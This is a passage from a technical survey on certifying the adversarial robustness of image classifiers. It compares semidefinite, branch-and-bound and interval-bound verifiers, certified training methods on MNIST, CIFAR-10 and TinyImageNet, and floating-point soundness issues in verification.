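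SDP-FO needs far less memory than an interior-point method. For a network with N activations, an interior-point method works with a matrix of about N² entries, and solving its equations takes memory proportional to N⁴. Dathathri and colleagues estimate that a network with 10,000 activations would require about 10 petabytes. SDP-FO stores a limited number of vectors of length N, so its memory grows linearly with N.

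### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The main tests used two convolutional architectures, CNN-A (about 200,000 parameters and 10,000 activations) and CNN-B (about 2 million parameters and 20,000 activations). "Adv" means adversarial training, and "Mix" means training on an equal mixture of ordinary and adversarial losses. The suffix "-4" marks CIFAR-10 networks trained with perturbations of 4.4/255, twice the usual size. For each dataset, all figures in the table come from the same 500 test images.

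| Network | Dataset and ε | Verification-agnostic? | PGD accuracy | Certified by SDP-FO | Certified by the linear programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-NN | MNIST, 0.1 | No | 86.4% | 85.2% | 39.5% |
| LP-NN | MNIST, 0.1 | No | 81.2% | 80.2% | 79.4% |
| PGD-NN | MNIST, 0.1 | Yes | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
| MLP-Adv-B | MNIST, 0.1 | Yes | 84.0% | 79.2% | 33.2% |
| CNN-A-Adv | MNIST, 0.1 | Yes | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
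| MLP-Nor (ordinary training) | MNIST, 0.05 | Yes | 46.6% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Yes | 55.6% | 47.8% | 26.8% |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Yes | 62.0% | 46.0% | 20.4% |
| CNN-A-Mix | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Yes | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CNN-B-Adv | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Yes | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

On CNN-A-Adv for MNIST, the linear programme certifies 2 of 500 images and SDP-FO certifies 439. On one graphics processor, SDP-FO took at most about 15 minutes per instance for a fully connected network and three hours for a convolutional one. It ran for up to 150,000 steps on CIFAR-10.

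MLP-Adv-B and MLP-Nor come from Salman and colleagues and each have two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Dathathri and colleagues list a verified accuracy of 34.4% for a mixed-integer solver on MLP-Adv-B, but this is probably an error rate. Salman and colleagues gave 34.37% as the solver's upper bound on robust error for what appears to be the same network, which would make the solver's verified accuracy 65.6%. SDP-FO, an incomplete method, still verified more, at 79.2%, than the complete solver, which ran out of time.

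Verification-agnostic networks also differ considerably in how hard they are to verify. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, the linear programme certified 5.8% of images for CNN-A-Adv and 38.9% for CNN-A-Adv-4, which was trained with larger perturbations. SDP-FO certified about 40% for both. The stronger adversarial training made the linear programme's triangle relaxation nearly as good as SDP-FO's semidefinite relaxation, although the loss had no term to promote this. It also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 68.7% to 56.4%.

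Larger perturbations are much harder to certify. On MNIST, a CNN-A trained and tested at ε = 0.3 had a PGD accuracy of 80.0%, and SDP-FO certified 43.4%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, an adversarially trained CNN-A had a PGD accuracy of 30.6% and a verified accuracy of 18.0%.

### What the remaining distance to PGD can show

According to the table, the true robust accuracy of CNN-B-Adv is between 32.8% and 64.0%. The gap may come from a loose relaxation, a weak attack, or a solver that stopped before reaching the relaxation's optimum.

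Dathathri and colleagues measured how much of the gap between SDP-FO's bound and the violation found by PGD came from the solver. They used PGD-NN, which is small enough for the interior-point solver MOSEK. On ten random images, with activation limits from interval arithmetic, MOSEK's optimum was on average 0.80 above PGD's violation, and SDP-FO's bound was another 0.10 higher. SDP-FO therefore came close to the relaxation's optimum, and the 0.80 must come from the relaxation, the attack or both.

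A second experiment suggests that the relaxation accounted for most of it. Replacing interval arithmetic with CROWN for the activation limits raised verified accuracy on PGD-NN from 83.0% to 91.2%, against a PGD accuracy of 93.4%. So at least 8.2% of the images were robust but had not been certified before because their bounds were too loose. Better limits can't explain every improvement over 2018. On a network with one hidden layer, CROWN and interval arithmetic give the same limits, yet Grad-NN's verified accuracy rose from 80% to 85.2%. The two tests used different numbers of images, which may explain part of the rise.

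None of this shows that SDP-FO's bounds are exact. For CNN-A-Mix, the bound and the attack still differed by 0.60 on average. However, in the paper's plots for 100 images from each dataset, the bounds are close to the values that PGD attained, which is evidence that they are tight.

The distance also grows with network size. For adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, it is about 14 percentage points on CNN-A and 31 on CNN-B. Dathathri and colleagues report that it grew further in preliminary tests on larger networks, and say that scaling up will require a better relaxation or a better solver. They couldn't determine whether the relaxation or the solver was responsible because MOSEK can't handle even CNN-A.

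### Certifying an image generator

SDP-FO can also handle a quadratic φ, which Dathathri and colleagues demonstrated on a variational autoencoder for MNIST. In an autoencoder, an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. In the variational version, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each latent variable.

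The property requires the squared distance between the original image and the decoder's reconstruction to stay below 40.97 as long as each latent variable is within α standard deviations of its mean. This threshold is the median squared distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of a different digit.

A linear or mixed-integer verifier can't use a squared distance directly. It could bound each pixel separately and add up the worst cases, but a single reconstruction may not be able to reach all of them. Interval arithmetic bounds the pixels separately in this way, and it certifies half of the test images up to about α = 0.01. SDP-FO certifies half of them up to about α = 0.5. Its results closely match PGD's up to about α = 0.1, then drop below them. The decoder has about 10,000 activations, and each instance took up to seven hours.

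### Branch and bound overtakes SDP-FO

A branch-and-bound search that stops early still gives a valid upper bound on φ. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that its verifier, with early stopping, achieves consistently higher verified accuracy than SDP-FO in about a thousandth of the time.

β-CROWN's advantage over semidefinite methods comes from splitting the problem into cases, not from a tighter bound on each case. It bounds every case with straight lines, but each split removes the error at one neuron, and the method is fast enough to examine many cases. It can also improve the activation limits in earlier layers while it computes the final bound, whereas the triangle programme of Salman and colleagues keeps those limits fixed.

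This comparison also shows that SDP-FO's bound is inexact on every image that β-CROWN certifies and SDP-FO does not. For such an image, φ* is negative for some wrong label whose SDP-FO bound is zero or positive. No attack could have succeeded on these images, because β-CROWN's certificate proves that they have no adversarial examples.

### SDP-CROWN and Euclidean perturbations

Branch and bound works less well when the attacker's limit is a Euclidean distance. The allowed inputs then form a ball, but bound propagation computes its linear bounds over the smallest box that contains the ball. The corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, where n is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the factor is about 55.

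Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, keep the slopes that bound propagation chooses and use a semidefinite relaxation to improve the constant term. Network A on the disc of radius 1 shows the effect. Each neuron's input ranges from −√2 to √2, and the two chords add up to

F ≤ x1 + √2,

which gives a bound of 2.41. But the two inputs can't both be large, since (x1 + x2)² + (x1 − x2)² is at most 2. SDP-CROWN uses this to lower the constant to 1. The bound is then F ≤ x1 + 1, whose maximum on the disc is 2, the true maximum.

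In general, let g be the vector of chord slopes for n neurons whose inputs lie in a ball of radius ρ around zero. If all the neurons have positive weights in φ, the old constant is ρ times the sum of the slopes, and the new one is ρ times the Euclidean length of g. The new constant is smaller by a factor of up to √n, and Chiu and colleagues prove that no smaller constant is valid for these slopes. When the ball isn't centred at zero, the constant depends on a single multiplier, and any positive multiplier gives a valid bound. The method therefore adds one parameter per layer, whereas a full semidefinite relaxation needs about n².

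They tested it on the first 200 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The "Lipschitz bound" in the table is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change in its input.

| Network | Radius | PGD accuracy | SDP-CROWN | β-CROWN | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% | 36% | 29% |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% | 0% | 77% |
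| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 24/255 | 55.5% | 49% | 20% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5% | 3% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% | 5% | 47.5% |

ConvLarge for CIFAR-10 has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image on it, and β-CROWN took 289. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, two later branch-and-bound tools that add cutting planes, did little better than β-CROWN, with 6% each.

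Chiu and colleagues retrained all of these networks to have a small Lipschitz bound, because the guarantees would otherwise have been nearly vacuous. The networks are therefore not verification-agnostic. CNN-A and CNN-B share their names with Dathathri and colleagues' networks but have different weights, so their percentages are not comparable. The retraining also explains why the simple Lipschitz bound does so well. It is still unknown how much SDP-CROWN would certify on a network that had not been retrained this way.

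SDP-CROWN also loses some of the tightness of a full semidefinite relaxation. On the fully connected MNIST network, the full relaxation certified 53% of images, one point below PGD accuracy and 20 points above SDP-CROWN. It took about 0.3 hours per image and was too slow for any other network tested.

### Trying the fast verifier first

Any sound verifier's certificate is enough, so a user can run a fast one first and keep the slow one for the images that remain. Maleki and colleagues study such a cascade, with a linear relaxation followed by the semidefinite one. If the first verifier takes time T₁ per image and certifies a share p, and the second takes T₂, the average time is

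T₁ + (1 − p)·T₂.

They tested the cascade on Grad-NN and LP-NN with ε = 0.1. The semidefinite relaxation alone certified 88% of images on both networks and took 329 minutes per image on a six-core processor. The cascade certified the same 88% in 191 minutes per image on Grad-NN and 59 on LP-NN. T₁ is negligible here, so the fraction of time saved equals the share of images that the linear relaxation certifies, which is 42% on Grad-NN and 82% on LP-NN.

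They then split the semidefinite stage itself, solving a version with fewer constraints first and skipping constraints that barely change the bound. This reduced the times to 111 and 35 minutes. The paper's headline saving of about 90% comes from the 35-minute result.

A cascade can also certify more images than either verifier alone. In a harder test on Grad-NN, the linear relaxation certified 14% of images, the semidefinite one 22%, and the cascade 36%. The cascade's share equals the sum of the other two, so no image received both certificates. Maleki and colleagues attribute the gain to the semidefinite solver's failure to converge on some inputs, so it may come from the solver rather than from any difference between the relaxations.

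Maleki and colleagues describe the cascade as "model-agnostic", but both of their test networks came from certified training. On a verification-agnostic network, the first stage may certify almost no images. The linear programme certified 0.4% of images on CNN-A-Adv for MNIST and 2.2% on CNN-B-Adv, so nearly every image would still need the semidefinite stage. Starting with β-CROWN would make more sense for such networks, though they did not test this.

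### How large a network can be certified

CNN-B, which has 2 million parameters and 20,000 activations, is the largest verification-agnostic network in these experiments. SDP-FO certified between a third and a half of the test images on the two versions of CNN-B, for perturbations of 2/255 to every pixel value. Chiu and colleagues consider semidefinite solvers impractical above about 10,000 neurons, even on modern hardware. Further progress on networks of this size is therefore more likely to come from branch and bound.

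VGG16 is a standard ImageNet classifier, presumably trained in the ordinary way, and has far more parameters than CNN-B. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries on it in the 2026 competition. But a query can be settled by a counterexample instead of a proof, and 18 selected queries don't give a verified accuracy to compare with CNN-B's.

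## Training that makes bounds tighter

SDP-FO and β-CROWN compute tighter bounds for a network that is already trained. Verification-aware training instead keeps a bound that is fast to compute and changes the network until that bound is close to the true maximum. Researchers do this by minimising a loss computed from interval bounds, mixing such a loss with adversarial training, or penalising neurons that can switch on and off.

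### A loss computed from interval bounds

A classifier's usual training loss is the cross-entropy, ln(1 + Σ exp(φ_i)), where φ_i is the violation for wrong class i at the training image. This loss is close to zero when every φ_i is far below zero. Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each φ_i with its interval bound over the box. Because the loss rises with every φ_i, the result is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

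For Network A with threshold t = 3, the true maximum of φ is −1 and the worst-case loss is 0.31. The interval bound on φ is +1, which gives a loss of 1.31. An attack stuck in the flat region finds φ = −3 and a loss of 0.05, so adversarial training from that starting point would have almost nothing to correct. Interval training would keep changing the weights even though the property already holds. It can lower its loss by reducing the true maximum or by narrowing the gap between the maximum and the bound.

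Training with interval bounds gives the best results, although they are the loosest relaxation. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) cite work by Nikola Jovanović and co-authors that attributes this to optimisation. Gradient descent handles the losses from tighter relaxations badly because they can jump or react sharply to small changes in the weights.

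Interval training also needs a gradual start, so it usually begins with clean images and then raises ε from zero to its target over many epochs. The original method needed hundreds of these "ramp-up" epochs. Later work shortened the schedule with a special initialisation, an extra regulariser and batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer.

### Mixing the interval loss with an attack

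Pure interval training greatly reduces accuracy, so recent methods use a loss between the attack's lower bound and the interval upper bound. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes three of these methods, each with a parameter that runs from 0 (attack only) to 1 (intervals only). The figures below are for Network A with t = 3, the parameter at ½ and an attack that has found the worst input, (1, 0).

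- MTL-IBP averages the two losses, which gives 0.81.
- CC-IBP averages the two values of φ and then computes the loss. The average of −1 and +1 is 0, so the loss is 0.69.
- SABR applies interval arithmetic to a smaller box that contains the attack's input. With half the original radius, the bound on F is 3, so φ is at most 0 on this box and the loss is again 0.69.

None of these training losses is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. A sound verifier, usually branch and bound, has to prove that after training.

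The best setting depends strongly on ε. For CIFAR-10, De Palma sets CC-IBP's parameter, the weight on the interval bounds, to 0.01 at ε = 2/255 and to 0.5 at ε = 8/255.

### Penalising neurons that can switch

The third approach is to reduce the number of unstable neurons, which loosen the triangle relaxation and force branch and bound to split. In 2018, Kai Xiao and co-authors introduced a ReLU stability loss that adds −tanh(1 + l·u) for each neuron, where l and u are the limits on its input. The product l·u is negative only for an unstable neuron, so minimising this term pushes both limits to the same side of zero. They designed the loss for the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues.

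IBP-R, which De Palma also tests, adds a penalty proportional to −l·u for each unstable neuron and nothing for a stable one. The triangle relaxation of a ReLU has area −l·u/2, so IBP-R directly shrinks the triangles. For a very unstable neuron, such as one with l = −2 and u = 2, the tanh penalty has almost no gradient, whereas the IBP-R penalty is large and steep.

Neuron behaviour consistency, which Zongxin Liu and co-authors proposed in 2024, encourages each neuron to keep the same on/off state at different inputs near a training image. They report fewer unstable neurons and tighter neuron bounds on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and say the method can be combined with other kinds of training. Agreement between a few inputs doesn't prove that a neuron is stable on the whole box, so the verifier still has to check this.

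Other training methods reduce the number of neurons that switch state, without an explicit penalty. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) measured this in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark that reruns the main certified training methods in one code base. They fed 50 noisy copies of each image into MNIST networks and counted the neurons that switched state. Adversarial and certified training both produced far fewer of these neurons than ordinary training. At ε = 0.1, interval training produced about a third as many as EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training.

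Stable neurons do not make interval bounds exact, however. Add 3 inside each ReLU of Network A:

ReLU(x1 + x2 + 3) + ReLU(x1 − x2 + 3).

Both neurons are now always on, so the network is linear on the box and the triangle relaxation gives its true maximum, 8. Interval arithmetic gives 10. The error again comes from the shared x2, and making neurons stable does not remove it.

### The optimal box and the layer-by-layer box

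Mao, Müller and colleagues investigated what would repair it by comparing two boxes around a network's outputs. The optimal box is the smallest one that contains every output the network can produce from the allowed inputs. The layer-by-layer box is the one IBP computes.

If the outputs are the violations for the different wrong classes, the optimal box is enough to decide whether the network is robust. The upper end of each side is φ* for one wrong class, and the network is robust exactly when every φ* is negative. The box drops every relation between the outputs, such as whether two violations can peak at the same input, but robustness doesn't depend on these relations.

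Even the optimal box on the scores may not be enough to certify a robust prediction. Suppose the right class scores x + 1 and the wrong class scores x, with x in [−1, 1]. The ranges [0, 2] and [−1, 1] overlap, so they can't certify the prediction, even though the violation (the wrong class's score minus the right class's) is −1 at every input.

To compare the boxes exactly, the paper removes the ReLUs, which leaves a deep linear network. For two layers with weight matrices W1 and W2 and an input box of radius ε in every direction, the half-widths of the output boxes are

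|W2·W1|·ε for the optimal box and |W2|·|W1|·ε for the layer-by-layer box,

where the bars make every entry of a matrix positive. The optimal box multiplies first, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. IBP takes absolute values first and loses the cancellation.

Propagation tightness, τ, is the first half-width divided by the second. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means that it is useless. Network A without its ReLUs has

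W1 = [1, 1; 1, −1] and W2 = [1, 1],

so W2·W1 = [2, 0] and the output is 2·x1. On the box of radius 1, the optimal half-width is 2 + 0 = 2. With absolute values first, the product is [2, 2] and the half-width is 4, so τ = ½.

The two boxes agree for every input box if and only if, for each input and each output, all nonzero contributions from paths through the hidden neurons have the same sign, so none cancel. In the example, x1 reaches the output through weights 1 and 1, which don't cancel, but x2 reaches it through 1 and −1, which do.

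For a network with ReLUs, a local version of τ uses only the neurons that are on at a given input. At (0.5, 0.2), both neurons of Network A are on and the local τ is ½. At (0.2, 0.5), only the first is on and the local τ is 1. The local value is exact only while no neuron switches on or off, so it was checked against a mixed-integer solver on small MNIST networks trained at ε = 0.05. The average error was at most 0.5% at radii up to 0.05 and 2.2% at a radius of 0.1.

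### What a network gives up for exact intervals

Non-negative weights would satisfy the condition, but they severely limit what a network can compute. The condition also allows negative weights, but it still fixes the signs of most weights.

If no weight is zero, all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so the paths through any one hidden neuron determine the signs of the whole matrix W2·W1. For any two inputs and two outputs, the product of the four corresponding signs is positive, because each weight on the paths through a single hidden neuron appears twice. Any three of the signs therefore determine the fourth. Such a network can't compute both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, because their signs are +, +, + and −, and the product of these is negative.

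With d inputs and d outputs, one can freely choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs, which is 19 out of 100 for d = 10. Any two outputs must respond either in the same direction for every input or in opposite directions for every input. A classifier with ten classes needs more varied responses. For example, one class may depend on a stroke at the top of the image and the absence of one at the bottom, while another depends on both strokes.

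Zero weights can keep interval bounds exact. If the first layer just copies x1 and x2, each input has a single path to each output, so nothing can cancel, and the second layer can compute both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 with exact bounds. A ReLU that is off has the same effect as a zero weight. This fits the observation, cited in *CTBENCH*, that interval training switches many neurons off to gain precision.

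In Baader and colleagues' theorem about max(x1, x2), the obstacle comes from the ReLU itself. The obstacle here is different, because these linear networks contain no ReLU.

### How tightness depends on width, depth and training

An untrained network is nowhere near the condition. With random weights centred on zero, the effect of one input on one output is a sum of d terms with random signs, where d is the number of hidden neurons. Such a sum grows like √d, while the sum of absolute values grows like d. For two linear layers with Gaussian weights, the ratio of the expected half-widths is

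τ(d) = √π·Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d·Γ(d/2)) ≈ √(π/(2d)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. This gives 0.79 for two hidden neurons and 0.056 for 500. Depth makes matters worse much faster. Each further pair of layers can multiply τ by a factor this small, so a linear network with six layers and 500 neurons in each hidden layer starts below 0.0002. Making all the weights smaller doesn't help, because both boxes shrink together.

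Interval training then raises τ. Mao and colleagues prove, for linear networks, that a small gradient step on the part of the loss caused by the perturbation never reduces τ, to first order. The proof needs strong assumptions, including that τ is the same for every input-output pair. The experiments support the result for ReLU networks. The table gives results for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. COLT, which runs attacks inside relaxed hidden layers, uses no interval bounds.

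| Training | τ at 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy | Verified accuracy | τ at 8/255 | Ordinary accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (adversarial) | 0.001 | 81.2% | Not given | 0.007 | 69.3% | Not given |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

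Ordinary accuracy falls as τ rises, at both radii. Verified accuracy is less consistently related to τ. At 2/255, IBP-R has by far the highest verified accuracy of the methods that use interval bounds, with a τ of only 0.033. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications, so some of the difference may be due to tuning. But *CTBENCH*, which tuned its methods under one procedure, found the same pattern. At small radii, the networks with the highest verified accuracy had the lowest τ, close to zero. At large radii, there was no clear relationship.

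The best certified networks at small radii have loose interval bounds. This doesn't prevent certification, because a different verifier certifies them. A little interval training evidently helps branch and bound finish, and more of it lowers accuracy without further benefit.

Width and depth also affect how well a trained network can be certified. When Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10, the share of training images that interval bounds could certify peaked at seven layers. The share kept rising with width, up to 16 times the usual width, but the gains shrank. They attribute the difference to how much tightness training has to recover, because the initial loss is exponential in depth but only polynomial in width. Wider versions of the standard seven-layer network, CNN7, had higher verified accuracy in ten of eleven comparisons, mostly by less than one percentage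 point.

### Copying an adversarially trained network

Two methods from 2026 try to recover accuracy by training a student network to imitate a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same architecture that is robust against attacks but hard to verify. An interval term in the training loss keeps the student verifiable.

De Palma's CC-Dist adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss based on the distance between the student's features and the teacher's, where features are the activations just before the last layer. Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, this raised ordinary accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and verified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, it raised ordinary accuracy by one point and left verified accuracy about the same.

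AD-CERT (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*) compares output probabilities instead. The student is trained to match, on an attacked image, the teacher's probabilities on the clean image. This gives the difference between the student's class scores a finite target. If the teacher gives the right class 80% and a wrong class 5%, the student's scores for the two should differ by ln 16, or about 2.8. Ordinary adversarial training always favors a larger difference, which presumably also makes the network steeper and its bounds looser.

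The interval term is still essential. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small images in 200 classes, ordinary accuracy rose steadily as the term's weight decreased, but verified accuracy rose only at first and then collapsed.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The next table compares adversarial and certified training of CNN7 at the same perturbation size. The AD-CERT figures come from Melis and colleagues and the rest from *CTBENCH*. True robust accuracy lies between the values in the last two columns.

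| Dataset and ε | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD (adversarial) | 88.7% | 72.4% | About 0% |
| | IBP | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD (adversarial) | 78.7% | 35.9% | About 0% |
| | IBP | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |
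| | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD (adversarial) | 46.8% | 33.2% | About 0% |
| | IBP | 26.8% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| | MTL-IBP | 36.0% | 28.5% | 27.7% |
| | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT's ordinary accuracy is 9 points lower than that of adversarial training at the smaller radius and 25 points lower at the larger one. Ordinary training reaches 91.3%, nearly 38 points higher than AD-CERT at 8/255. The gap is very small on MNIST, where AD-CERT at ε = 0.1 has 99.25% ordinary accuracy, compared with 99.50% for ordinary training, and 98.53% verified accuracy.

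The "about 0%" figure is based on only the first ten images, none of which the verifier certified within 1,000 seconds each. Even if it could certify 26% of all images, it would fail on ten in a row about one time in 20. De Palma ran a better test on the first 500 images, allowing up to 600 seconds for each. On CIFAR-10, his teachers had a verified accuracy of 1.2% at 2/255 and 0% at 8/255, compared with 64.4% and 35.8% for the students. On TinyImageNet, however, the teacher reached 17.4%, more than half of the student's 32.6%. That teacher had a much stronger penalty on the size of its weights than the CIFAR-10 teachers, which may have made it easier to verify.

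Nor do these low figures hold for every adversarially trained network, as SDP-FO's results on the smaller CNN-A and CNN-B showed.

CNN7 may also be the wrong architecture for large perturbations. SortNet, whose architecture limits how fast its outputs can change, has a verified accuracy of 40.4% at 8/255 and an ordinary accuracy of 54.8%. All the ReLU networks in these comparisons have much lower verified accuracy.

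### How much of the progress is tuning

At 2/255, AD-CERT reaches 65.08% verified accuracy, 0.48 points above the published 64.60% for CC-Dist. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings, it reached only 59.80%. The change of teacher and settings thus lowered CC-Dist's result by 4.8 points, ten times the difference between the two methods. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

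*CTBENCH* had already found that older methods looked weak partly because nobody had tuned them properly. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that one pair of ordinary and certified accuracies isn't enough to rank methods that trade one for the other. They therefore ran an automatic search with 300 trials per method on each benchmark and compared whole trade-off curves. Almost all published results fell below the new curves. The 2020 method CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6 points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

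At a radius of 2/255, the newer methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, still clearly outperform the others. At 8/255, each of the four methods achieves some of the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, and plain IBP is among the best when ordinary accuracy matters more. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the test set, and De Palma says he did so to allow a fair comparison with earlier work. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate validation images instead, every method's curve on CIFAR-10 was worse, so the verified accuracies in the table above are probably somewhat optimistic.

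### A network shaped for one verifier

The case for verification-aware training is that robustness is of little use as a guarantee if nobody can prove it. De Palma's CIFAR-10 teacher is more robust against attacks than its student (73.3% versus 70.7%), but verifiers can prove the teacher robust on almost none of the images.

However, training for a bound that is quick to compute can leave little for a better verifier to improve. Attacks put an upper limit of 56.10% on the true robust accuracy of the IBP network at 2/255, and the verifier already certifies 55.99%, so even a perfect verifier could add only 0.11 points. It could add up to 3.3 points for AD-CERT and up to 72 for the adversarially trained network. Similarly, the semidefinite relaxation added little to the triangle relaxation on LP-NN.

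The best training settings also depend on the verifier. De Palma varied the weight of the teacher's influence and certified the resulting networks both with branch and bound and with less compute-intensive methods (IBP and CROWN). At 2/255, the weight that maximized the number of certified images was lower for IBP and CROWN than for branch and bound.

Most recent work tunes networks for verification by branch and bound, which gives up much of the saving in computation that motivated certified training. Verifying the networks on the trade-off curves for MTL-IBP and SABR at 2/255 took Kaulen and colleagues 1,311 and 1,585 hours. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 and 227 hours without changing the curves. Kaulen and colleagues want the field to return to networks that can be certified by a verifier that needs little computation. De Palma notes that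 branch and bound is also too slow to check each input as it arrives in deployment.

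## Exact mathematics and floating-point computation

The exactness theorems and most verifiers' soundness proofs apply to networks that compute with real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and round results to fit. Single precision (float32), a common format for neural networks, has 24 significant binary digits, so one operation can introduce a relative error of up to 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Double precision (float64) has 53 significant binary digits.

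A proof about real numbers can therefore fail in practice for three reasons. The solver may stop slightly short of the optimum, rounding may introduce errors into the verifier's calculations, and the deployed network may compute a slightly different function from the one the verifier analysed.

### A margin smaller than the rounding error

Suppose the right class scores 1 + x1 + x2 + x3 + x4, the wrong class always scores 1.00000012, and each input lies between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 1. The violation is largest when all four inputs are at their lower limits, where the right class scores 1.0000002. So φ* is −8 × 10⁻⁸ and the property holds. Interval arithmetic gives exactly this value because each input appears only once.

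Single precision has no number between 1 and 1.00000012, so 1 + 5 × 10⁻⁸ rounds to 1. A program that starts from 1 and adds the inputs one at a time therefore ends at 1. The right class then scores less than the wrong class, and φ is +1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the input that shows the bound is exact in real arithmetic is a counterexample for the deployed network. The rounding error, 2 × 10⁻⁷, is two and a half times the certified margin.

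A program that adds the four inputs first and the 1 last gets 1.00000024, and the property holds again. The verdict thus depends on the order of addition, which the network's mathematical description does not specify.

Few images have margins this small. But an exact bound certifies an image whenever the maximum is negative, however close to zero, so it leaves no allowance for rounding error.

### Stopping before the optimum

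A solver that maximises φ over a relaxation approaches the optimum from below, so if it stops early, its value may not be a valid upper bound. Dual methods approach from above, so their bound is valid even if they stop early. On Network A, the dual bound 1 + λ + 1/(2λ) is lowest at λ = 1/√2, and stopping at λ = 0.7 gives a bound only 0.00007 higher.

SDP-FO, the first-order semidefinite solver of Dathathri and colleagues, works in this way, but its bound also includes a correction for every activation if the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix is negative. The Lanczos algorithm estimates this eigenvalue from trial vectors, none of which can give a value below the true one. Any error therefore makes the estimate too high and the bound too low. With 10,000 activations, an error of 10⁻⁵ in the eigenvalue lowers the bound by 0.05.

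Dathathri and colleagues therefore recompute the eigenvalue with a full decomposition for every bound they report. On a large convolutional network this takes 5 minutes, compared with 0.2 seconds for the iterative estimate, though the two values were very close in practice. They call the decomposition exact because it doesn't iterate towards an answer, but it also runs in floating point, so a strict proof would need a further allowance for rounding error.

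### Numerical tests of exactness

Floating-point results can't establish that two real numbers are equal, so experiments on exactness rely on thresholds. Meeting Zhang's threshold, a ratio of 1,000 between the two largest eigenvalues of the solution matrix, shows only that the matrix is close to rank one.

Passing the test is good evidence that the gap is small or zero, but it doesn't prove exactness. Suppose a neuron's input is the vector (1, 0.06), whose first coordinate is the input's value. The matrix for this vector and the constant 1 has an eigenvalue ratio of about 1,100, so it passes the test. But the vector isn't quite parallel to (1, 0), which represents the constant 1, so the relaxation allows the neuron to output up to 1.0009 instead of 1.

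A witness gives a firmer result because the relaxation gap is at most the difference between a valid upper bound and the value at the witness, apart from any rounding error in those two values.

### Rounding in the verifier's own arithmetic

Complete verifiers have returned wrong answers because of rounding. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that two verifiers were unsound for this reason. They warned that users who need sound results have few tools to choose from, especially if they run their networks on accelerated software.

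The standard remedy is directed rounding, in which the verifier stores each quantity as an interval and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the true value always stays inside. In the example with four inputs, a double-precision verifier with directed rounding computes a lower bound of about 1.0000002 on the right class's score and certifies the property. The certificate is correct in real arithmetic but wrong for the single-precision program that starts from 1. If the verifier instead computes the sum in single precision and in the program's order, its lower bound is 1 and it doesn't certify the property. Directed rounding accounts for the verifier's own rounding errors, but the certificate covers the deployed network only if the verifier also models that network's precision and order of operations.

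In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) explain why few verifiers have even the first kind of protection. Some tools propagate bounds with directed rounding but rely on a mixed-integer solver for completeness, which may lose the guarantee. PyRAT rounds soundly on CPUs, but its GPU version uses PyTorch, which doesn't let a program choose the rounding direction.

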